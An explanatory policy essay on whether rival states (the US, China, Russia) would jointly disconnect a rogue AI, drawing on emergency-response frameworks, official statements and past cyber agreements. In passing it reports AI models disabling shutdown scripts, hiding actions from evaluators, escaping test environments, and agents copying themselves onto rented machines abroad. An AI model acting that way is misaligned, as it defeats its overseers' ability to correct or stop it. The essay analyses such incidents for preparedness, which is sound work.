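# Would rival states cooperate against a rogue AI, or suspect a disguised attack?

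## What an AI emergency would ask of rival governments

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes actions its developer and operator did not authorise and cannot promptly stop. It could spread to other countries because an AI model is a large file, and any person or AI system able to copy the file and rent enough computers can run it. If copies crossed borders, governments that treat one another as military rivals might need each other's help within hours. The United States, China and Russia would find it hard to get that help from one another, because a request for it could be a trick.

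Suppose a laboratory in the United States finds that one of its models is running without authorisation on rented machines in the United States, China and Russia. The laboratory shuts off its own copies, but those on the rented machines keep running. Its engineers do not know who or what opened the rental accounts, and they are not sure they have found every machine. The US government orders the American data centres offline, then sends the Chinese and Russian governments a list of data centres in their countries and asks them to cut those off within hours.

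This scenario is no longer wholly hypothetical. In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own) reached real outside systems without authorisation, including the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to the American state broadcaster VOA, an Australian government health data portal. No known incident has yet required rival states to disconnect anything together.

The call for help could also come from China. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagined China learning that a laboratory in a third country had trained a system that was amassing resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing would want to reach Washington, and the two governments might have only minutes to act.

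### Why borders matter

A government can generally order a shutdown only on its own soil. American police can enter a data centre in Virginia but not one in Guizhou or Moscow, where an American court order has no force. This limit delays ordinary criminal cases, but it can make a shutdown useless against software that copies itself, because a copy still running in one country can rent machines in another as soon as they come back online. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them.

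Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, splits the response into two steps. Containment cuts the system off from what it runs on, chiefly data centres, networks and electric power. Neutralisation removes the system itself. It has to come before anyone lifts the containment, because the system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, which could restart the incident if governments reconnect too early. If a system is entrenched worldwide, Gruetzemacher argues, either states coordinate or one of them violates the sovereignty of others. He treats the geopolitics as outside the scope of his framework.

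*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, examines three ways Washington might try to act alone in the extreme case of an AI that has spread around the globe and threatens catastrophe. The options are nuclear detonations in space, whose electromagnetic pulse can burn out electronics on the ground; a shutdown of the whole internet; and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system.

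One detonation produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Even then, ordinary walls might shield many of the computers. Other nuclear powers could not tell the operation from a first strike unless Washington had convinced them beforehand. Vermeer found none of the three options reliable and concluded that governments need to coordinate before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to individual data centres, though he thinks they probably belong in any overall strategy. The hypothetical case relies on those local measures, and Washington would have to ask other governments to carry them out outside US territory.

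### When an AI is rogue and when control is lost

Loss of control means that no person or institution can reliably correct or shut down an AI system. This is a stronger claim than calling the system rogue. In the hypothetical case, the model is rogue because its laboratory cannot stop it, but three governments acting together may still be able to. If they can, control has not been lost. They would use joint disconnection, in which two or more states coordinate to cut off the computers, data centres or network links that a rogue AI uses.

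Writers define "loss of control" differently. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, limits the term to systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Vermeer's definition requires only that a system operate outside human control and in ways that its developers or users did not intend. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies the term to security incidents that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, though these probably would not meet the stricter definition.

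Disagreement over what counts as an emergency can delay the response. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France through a simulated crisis in which criminals used an AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The officials also found international negotiation too slow for the crisis. Each group came from a single government and met in one room, whereas rival governments would have to settle the same question at a distance while questioning each other's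 motives.

### Five things one state can ask of another

Washington's message in the hypothetical case contains several requests, and Beijing or Moscow could grant some and refuse the rest. A state can ask another to acknowledge a warning, share technical evidence, act on its own territory, act at the same time as others, and let others verify what it did. Each request requires more trust than the one before, because the helping state would lose more if the other side is lying or breaks its word.

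Acknowledging a warning means confirming that the message arrived, that the right people have read it and that someone will answer when Washington calls again. If the warning is false, Beijing loses only a few minutes, but it can no longer plead ignorance later, so even an acknowledgment is not certain. Ruhl notes that China has ignored crisis lines before, including during the spy balloon incident of 2023. The AI incident channel, a warning line that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026, would mainly serve this level of cooperation. The experts VOA interviewed thought the two countries might set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect talks on technological cooperation.

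Sharing technical evidence exposes more, because each side could study the records for what they reveal about the sender. Washington would send network addresses, fingerprints of the model's files and descriptions of its traffic, and Beijing and Moscow would send back logs from the machines at those addresses. Chinese intelligence officers could use an American list of suspect machines in China to work out how far American agencies see into Chinese networks, and they would keep that knowledge after the crisis. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the US–China channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Even the European officials in the exercises by Shamir and colleagues had to debate whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted partners or widely, including with potential adversaries.

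Rival governments could practise sharing evidence in calmer conditions by discussing an incident that is already over. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, proposes that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the technical details of the Hugging Face incident and take questions. This would probably reveal less than sharing evidence about a live incident, and the Chinese side would learn what a genuine American account of such an incident looks like.

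A state that helps by acting on its own territory loses money and services. The data centres on Washington's list also do other customers' work, perhaps for hospitals or ministries, and Beijing would be interrupting that work on the basis of a rival's claim. It could reconnect the machines later, but it could not undo any harm done in the meantime. It might not manage an orderly shutdown, either. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which American officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack. The players wanted to shut down vehicles, drones and robots at risk inside the United States, but doubted that their government could do it. They had no good list of what to unplug, and many of the machines belonged to companies whose cooperation they would need at short notice.

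A state that acts at the same moment as others has to trust them to do their part, as well as believe the warning. Beijing would need to believe that the American and Russian machines will shut down at the agreed minute, because a copy of the AI left running in either country could spread again and make China's own shutdown useless. Washington and Moscow would also know from the timetable when part of China's computing would be offline and its engineers busy. The American players in the RAND exercises had the same worry about their own country and asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was occupied.

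Verification would demand the most of a host government. It lets one state check another's claim without having to trust it, and here it could mean readings of a building's power use, copies of its logs, or visits by engineers. Washington would have good reason to ask for it, because a data centre that appears inactive may still hold the model, and a government that seizes the machines also acquires an advanced American model, which it can wipe or keep. But a check thorough enough to establish whether the model is gone would let a rival see the chips, the customers and possibly the military work inside the building, and the rival would still have that information after the emergency.

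Governments need not take these steps in order. Beijing could quietly cut off a data centre while refusing to hand over any logs, or without answering Washington's message. That would help, but Washington would not know Beijing had acted, or when it was safe to bring its own machines back online.

### Refusing a true warning, obeying a false one

If a government refuses the request and the warning is true, the copies on its soil keep running, its own networks are as exposed as anyone's, and the American shutdown may accomplish nothing. But a government that complies with a false warning damages itself for a rival's benefit.

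Past dealings make the refusal plausible. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative to restrict a capability. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, according to people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The Center for American Progress, however, thinks Beijing probably sees the greatest danger in an American laboratory that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, which might make it take an American warning seriously. That is an inference with no Chinese document behind it, but it is compatible with Sullivan's view. Beijing could readily believe that an American laboratory had lost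 control of a model and still distrust the list of data centres that came with the warning.

The refusal comes from fear of a disguised attack, a hostile operation that the attacker presents as an accident, as the work of a rogue AI, or as a request for help against one. A false request takes unusually little effort because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The victim shuts down its own payment systems or research computers, at a time the attacker chose. The request could also be partly true. Washington could face a real rogue AI and add a few data centres that it wanted shut down anyway to the list, and Beijing would find it hard to identify them in the time allowed.

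The RAND exercises show how much the right response to an attack depends on who is behind it. In the scenario that Smith and colleagues used, an attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was responsible. If it was China, players said, the attack was an act of war, and they wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they said the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They did not think a government could do both. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only later in the game, after a fictional week had passed.

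Every player in these four two-hour sessions was on the American side, and nobody played a Beijing receiving Washington's request. The sessions are therefore evidence of how American officials might reason after the United States is hit. The players named some measures they would take whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The recipient of a request could probably do the same. If it found something odd in one of the listed data centres, it could isolate that centre for its own protection without first deciding whether Washington was honest.

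The remaining data centres are those where the recipient finds nothing or has no time to look. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that some events should be reported to other governments at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single party can see the whole course of the danger. These events include a developer's loss of control over its system and the removal of a model's files from the developer's possession, both of which occur in the hypothetical case. The advice is sensible for the sender, but it means the recipient gets the warning when there is least evidence to support it. If Beijing waits until Washington can point to damage, cutting off the listed data centres may no longer stop anything.

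## What Beijing, Moscow and Washington say about losing control of AI

A government that doubts an AI system can escape its operators will probably treat a warning about an escaped system as a pretext. China's official texts acknowledge the danger and have described it in more detail each year since 2024. President Trump says AI needs watching but opposes international rules for it. President Putin's speeches on AI in late 2026 were mostly about people using it against Russia and barely mentioned systems that nobody controls.

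### Three editions of a Chinese framework

The fullest Chinese text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee, writes it under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The committee has published an edition every September since 2024. It wrote the first edition to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI.

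TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The committee gave it one sentence, under a heading that placed it "in the future". The sentence describes a risk that AI would acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". A model that rented machines abroad and ran copies of itself on them would already be doing the first two.

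The 2025 edition added remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also imagined a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in a system's intelligence before it began gathering resources, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. TC260 released this edition jointly with China's national computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles cyber incidents. The team's involvement is relevant because it would probably read any American list of suspect machines.

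By September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cited industry reports that models had already altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hidden their actions from evaluators, and broken out of test environments into real outside systems. The framework now classes such behaviour as a flaw in the technology itself, and its preface calls for vigilance about whether self-improving AI will outrun human foresight and control.

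In the same edition, the committee cautions that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could decide on its own to attack and then do so, in severe cases causing a large cyber incident without warning. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had attacked Chinese systems without orders, and asked for help, Chinese officials would find that kind of event described in their own country's guidance, but they would still have to decide whether it had happened this time.

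TC260's framework also shows suspicion of the United States. Its first and third editions both list as a safety risk that certain countries maliciously use export controls to disrupt the AI supply chain. Neither edition names a country, but the description fits American limits on chip sales to China.

The framework is guidance and has no legal force. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other agencies issued a firmer policy, which names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to better detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to a Reuters story in The Standard (2026). Chinese officials are also drafting a mandatory safety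 standard for agents.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is written mainly for a domestic audience, although TC260 publishes an official English translation and the 2025 edition includes calls to share information about new AI threats. TC260 released that edition at a Chinese cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first edition had already led to technical standards that Chinese companies must follow. If that is right, the framework is better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than a diplomatic speech would be, because the government has little to gain from misleading its own engineers. Sheehan and Singer also judge that Beijing gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

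### AI in China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. Two months after the plan came out, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

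Inclusion on a list is weak evidence for such a large conclusion, because "AI security" can cover a leak of personal data or a wave of faked videos as well as a rogue AI. Zhang and colleagues themselves find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and they call the country's mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness underdeveloped.

The most practical document they describe is a set of emergency guidelines that TC260 issued in September 2025 for companies that provide generative AI services. The committee sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and explains how to prepare for them, spot them early, deal with them and recover afterwards. In the hypothetical case from the previous section, the provider is an American laboratory, and the Chinese company involved is a data centre that rented machines to an unknown customer. The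 data centre's managers would need instructions from the government, and guidelines for AI providers may not help them much.

The plan does give Chinese emergency officials a reason to treat AI as part of their job. An official whose list of hazards already includes AI can pass an American warning to a superior without first arguing that AI emergencies happen.

### Accepting the danger, rejecting the call to slow down

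At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to build early warning and emergency response systems and to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). On 19 November, he told Trump in Shenzhen that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026).

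Between those two occasions the Chinese Foreign Ministry appeared to take the opposite line. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Two days later the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

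The English wording makes Guo sound more dismissive of AI risk than he was. The Chinese, which the Hong Kong news service etnet printed in *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Amodei's essay contained two such narratives, one about AI and one about China. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he called a Chinese lead in the technology a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. Guo may have been objecting mainly to the part about China.

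Guo's remarks the next day support that reading. Asked again about the American calls for a slowdown, he said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to the new edition of the framework, which TC260 had released the day before, and named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

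Chinese state newspapers were blunter about American motives. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily described the executives' agreement as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. So the Chinese state can say that AI may escape control and, in the same week, treat an American who warns of it as a competitor seeking an advantage. An American president who asked for data centres to go offline would face the same suspicion and have much less time to dispel it.

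Chinese officials may find it easiest to believe in a danger from the United States. On 13 September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. His statement partly supports the Center for American Progress's guess that Beijing worries most about American laboratories, but he could have meant an American agency using a model on purpose rather than a loss of control.

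### Moscow's fear of a foreign hand on the switch

Putin's fullest recent remarks on AI come from a conference that the Russian bank Sberbank held in Moscow on 26 November 2026. He said that growing autonomy and the arrival of AI agents could make AI a powerful tool in human hands, for creation or for harm, and could multiply people's mistakes and malice. Interfax's *Президент России призвал избежать лишних запретов и блокировок* also reports that he called for protecting the state and its critical infrastructure without excessive bans. He mentioned a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in October, which he said specialists were calling "black October". Throughout, Putin described AI as a tool that people use, and he did not suggest that it might stop obeying them.

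Putin spoke more vividly about foreign control. Kommersant reported in *Путин* that he said Russia must not end up in a position where someone abroad presses a button and everything stops working, or where someone starts covertly using a program for their own ends. He recalled foreign partners who "simply left" and abandoned Russian enterprises, apparently meaning the companies that withdrew after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He wanted Russia to build its own AI models and control their safety and behaviour itself.

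At the 2026 meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign policy forum, he had raised a different worry. According to Kommersant, he said the spread of AI might make people all alike and lead to "digital totalitarianism". That worry is about AI's effect on society, and it also leaves out the case of a system that escapes human control.

He came closest to the subject at the November conference, where he proposed defining which actions AI agents may not perform without human supervision and insuring against their errors. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) reports the proposal, though Pravda.ru is a weaker authority than the other two outlets. Requiring human supervision implies that agents might otherwise act wrongly, but that falls far short of the Chinese committee's account of models that disable their own shutdown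 scripts.

These are a president's public speeches, mostly to audiences interested in business and technology, and Russia's security services may think differently in private. Even so, they are a discouraging guide to how Moscow would respond. Putin warns about foreigners pressing a button that stops everything, and an American request to cut off Russian data centres would look to him very much like that. He might give more weight to a warning that a foreign model was running covertly on Russian machines, because he has described that danger himself. But he would then probably ask which government had put it there.

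### Trump's guardrails and an unwritten understanding

Trump tends to pair opposition to global AI regulation with calls for caution. He has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI. VOA reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful". After his meetings there, he told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. He did not say what the guardrails would be.

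Trump's November remarks were consistent with his position on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. He had accepted then that the government could set guardrails, but complained that negative forces were exaggerating the problem, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". Anyone who sees AI as a race will scrutinise a rival's request to switch machines off, and Trump might react to a Chinese warning about an American model much as the Chinese newspapers reacted to Amodei's essay.

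Trump's dislike of global regulation is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. An American president could agree to disconnect a data centre for a night in an emergency without accepting any international rule. His dislike would matter more beforehand, when governments would have to agree on triggers and inspection rights in a form he might well call globalist. But he does not object to every arrangement with Beijing, since he and Xi agreed in September to set up the AI incident channel.

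In June 2026 the US administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. According to Xiao's summary, they cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious actors, and promote the testing of advanced models. A rogue AI that attacked a power grid would fall under several of these topics. Xiao does not mention any provision specifically about a model that its developer cannot stop.

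The most concrete commitment reported concerns the military. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this, so the public has only Bessent's account and cannot tell which decisions the commitment covers or what "involved" requires. A commander who approves an AI's recommendation in two seconds could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

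Even a precise version would cover only systems that armed forces choose to use, not a commercial model running on rented machines after its laboratory has lost the ability to stop it. It could also make it harder for a government to convince its rival that a machine acted alone. If each has assured the other that a human takes part in every military decision, an attack from a military network would look like something a human approved.

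### Four points in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration, which would have been a natural place to mention a danger common to all three. They did not. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points:

1. The three countries committed themselves to reforming the United Nations.
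2. They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
3. They hold that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, and that states should respect the immunity of officials.
4. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

Xi raised AI with Trump the same day, in their separate meeting, but the one document that Moscow also agreed to did not mention it. The nuclear dialogue is the most likely place for all three to discuss it, since an AI system that got into a missile-warning network would be a nuclear risk. But the leaders set no date for that dialogue, and China has consistently refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals. Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced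 to comply with it.

### From statements to conduct

Of the three governments, then, China's would find it easiest to believe that a rogue AI could exist. Disbelief would therefore not be a reason for it to refuse a request for help, but its fear of a trick would remain. Its belief may even make a trick easier, because a disguised attack works best on a victim who already believes in the danger the attacker cites.

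Recent conduct on both sides gives grounds for that fear. Xiao, a proponent of cooperation at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that Washington asks to discuss shared AI risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for technical discussions, but by early September it had not published an agenda for them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meetings, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Chinese officials who already dispute Washington's control over who may use which machines could easily see a US list of data centres to disconnect as another attempt at such control. Xiao warns that governments this distrustful of each other may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack.

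China's statements are probably a better guide to how it would receive a warning about an American model than to whether it would warn others about its own. Xi has said publicly that AI must always remain under human control, so an official who reported that a Chinese model had escaped would be reporting a failure to do what Xi asked. Such an escape is plausible, since in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

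Chinese technology did help with an escaped American system in one recent case. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Xiao cites the episode to show the importance of international cooperation. But Z.ai publishes the model for anyone to download, so Hugging Face did not have to ask Beijing, and no Chinese official had to decide whether to believe an American account of the attack.

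## How earlier cyber agreements between the three rose and collapsed

Since 2013 the United States has made cyber agreements with Russia and with China, and China and Russia have made one with each other. The negotiators were thinking about spies and criminals, but they promised some of what Washington would ask for if it needed help against a rogue AI: a prompt answer, technical evidence, and action against people or computers in the helping country. The American agreements with Moscow broke down along with relations between the two countries. The one with Beijing faded more slowly, and it is hard to tell how much it achieved.

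### One meeting, then Crimea

Presidents Obama and Putin announced the first agreement at a summit in Northern Ireland in June 2013. They created several emergency communication links and a working group that would assess new threats and propose joint measures. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, a fact sheet from that month, presents the package as a way to stop a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis.

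The United States and Russia defined the subject differently. Americans usually talk about cybersecurity, meaning the protection of systems and data, while Russian officials prefer "international information security", which also covers what people publish online. According to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), a chapter from the Russian think tank PIR Center, the negotiators settled on threats "to or in the use of" information technology, with the Americans supplying "to" and the Russians "in the use of".

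The group first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* records that the officials discussed crime, military uses and how to carry out the June measures, and agreed to meet regularly. They planned a second meeting in Russia for 2014, but it never took place.

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Washington stopped taking part in meetings of the Bilateral Presidential Commission, RFE/RL reported. The cyber group belonged to this commission, a set of committees that Obama had created with Putin's predecessor in 2009. About 20 working groups stopped work, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The State Department also suspended some police cooperation and redirected the money to Ukraine, according to Interfax's *U.S. suspends several cooperation projects with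 Russia, diverts funding to Ukraine*. Washington wanted to punish Russia for seizing territory, and suspending the commission was an easy way to do it. No dispute within the cyber talks had caused any of these steps.

Trump and Putin tried again in Hamburg in July 2017. Trump tweeted that they had discussed an "impenetrable Cyber Security unit" to guard against election hacking and other threats. Members of Congress objected strongly, accusing Russian intelligence agencies of interfering in the 2016 election. Trump then tweeted that he did not think such a unit could happen. According to the PIR Center chapter, this was the shortest of the attempts, lasting just a few days.

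In September 2020 Putin proposed a US–Russian agreement on preventing cyber incidents, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement about encounters at sea. He also proposed that each country guarantee not to interfere in the other's elections. Washington showed no interest in the guarantee. According to PIR Center, the Americans expected Russia to admit to the 2016 interference first, and they did not think anyone could verify such a promise. They would have similar difficulty verifying a Russian or Chinese assurance that a rogue AI was no longer running in a particular building.

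### The REvil arrests

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack caused a fuel crisis on the East Coast. American officials said the culprits might be in Russia but they did not believe the Russian government was involved. This allowed President Biden to ask Putin for help without accusing him of the attack. An American president asking Moscow to disconnect a rogue AI would likewise need to distinguish between what is happening on Russian soil and what the Russian state has done.

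The presidents met in Geneva on 16 June. Biden asked for action against ransomware gangs and handed over a list of 16 critical sectors that he wanted neither country to attack. Putin said that Russia had given detailed answers to every American request about cyber incidents, while Washington had ignored all of Russia's. They agreed to expert talks under their security councils, led by Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of the Russian council, and Anne Neuberger, the US deputy national security adviser for cyber issues.

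The experts worked with little publicity and had met online four times by mid-July. Shakirov describes their disagreements in *Mutual Warning*, an account from the autumn of 2022. The Americans wanted to concentrate on ransomware, while Moscow wanted a broader agenda that included attacks on military command systems. American intelligence agencies had to decide what information about suspects they could give Russia, and Russian investigators complained that they did not receive all they needed. Khramov thought the Americans mainly wanted to show voters at home that they had made the Russians arrest someone.

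The talks still produced results. By September 2021 the two governments were again using their 1999 treaty on mutual legal assistance in criminal cases, which had been practically frozen for years. The United States began to send missing evidence, and Russian authorities began to act against several gangs. In January 2022 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested 14 people in an operation against REvil, a gang that had attacked the meat processor JBS and the software company Kaseya. The FSB said it had acted on an American request. The White House welcomed the arrests and said one of the 14 was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

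Russia had acted on its own territory on the strength of a rival's evidence, which is much of what Washington would want in an AI emergency. But it acted seven months after the summit, and the request concerned a handful of suspects whose arrest did Moscow very little harm. Russia also wanted something in return. After the arrests, it sent the White House proposals for jointly protecting critical infrastructure, Khramov said in TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*.

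Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Khramov says the White House left the working group in March, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. He has an interest in presenting the break as Washington's choice, but Shakirov and the PIR Center also report that the Americans ended the talks. Both connect the decision to the invasion.

The criminal case against the REvil suspects continued after the talks ended. Russian courts kept the suspects in custody when the war began and had extended their detention three times by autumn. But by summer, security researchers had noticed that REvil was attacking again, on a smaller scale.

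According to Shakirov, the two governments also became more tolerant of hackers who attacked the other side. Russia's Foreign Ministry called Killnet, a group that attacked the United States and other NATO countries, a "community of Russian programmers", and Washington ignored pro-Ukrainian groups attacking Russia. A government with a similar attitude might be slow to stop a rogue AI running on its soil if the AI mostly harmed an enemy.

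### What Obama and Xi promised

The US and China reached their agreement during President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015. According to a joint statement from the U.S. Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies an advantage. The promise left both countries free to spy for military or political reasons.

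Another part of the agreement is closer to what an AI emergency would require. Each government promised to respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity, and to report on its investigations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, so a government that ignored a request would have to account for it a few months later.

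The officials kept to that schedule at first. They met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, with American cabinet members and China's minister of public security attending the first and third meetings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* reports that they launched a cyber hotline at the third meeting and agreed to begin sharing indicators, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an intrusion. That meeting took place more than a year after the summit and weeks before Obama left office.

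### Why Chinese hacking fell

Intrusions by Chinese groups fell sharply around the time of the agreement. The best-known figures are in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It counted 262 cases in which a group broke into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries or territories.

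Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives monthly figures from the same research. They fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, a drop of over 90 percent in about two years. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

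FireEye's figures cover only the compromises it saw through its products and its investigations for clients, and it acknowledged that its view varied by region. The monthly numbers include every compromise active in that month, so an intrusion that lasted half a year could be counted six times. Victims can also take months to notice an intruder, so some break-ins from the spring of 2016 had probably not come to light when FireEye published in June. The direction of the trend is probably right, but the last few points are likely too low.

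The decline also began too early for the agreement to fully explain it. FireEye dates it to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the summit. By July 2015 the monthly count was already over 40 percent below its April 2014 level. The later drop, from 40 a month to under five, coincided with the summit and the months that followed, so the agreement may have helped.

The threat of punishment fits the start of the decline better. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against foreign government personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and by September American newspapers reported that he was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. A week before Xi arrived, Obama publicly said he was preparing measures that would put significant strain on relations. Xi may have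 made the promise partly to avoid those sanctions, in which case it would make little sense to treat the agreement and the threat as separate causes.

Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military. At the end of 2015 he put its cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force, but that was too late to explain a decline that began in 2014. His anti-corruption campaign had started earlier and targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Army hackers who had been stealing company secrets on the side would have had good reason to stop.

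FireEye found no coordinated shift away from commercial targets, which one would expect if the hackers had been following the agreement. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. Another apparently stopped breaking into American organisations but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan, using American servers it had taken over. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

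None of this proves that Beijing broke the agreement, which prohibited theft for commercial advantage. FireEye often could not tell what a thief wanted the data for. Navigation technology, for example, is useful to both manufacturers and navies. The analysts also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups to the same degree, since the groups included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one of several influences. That seems about right, although one company's records cannot show how much each contributed.

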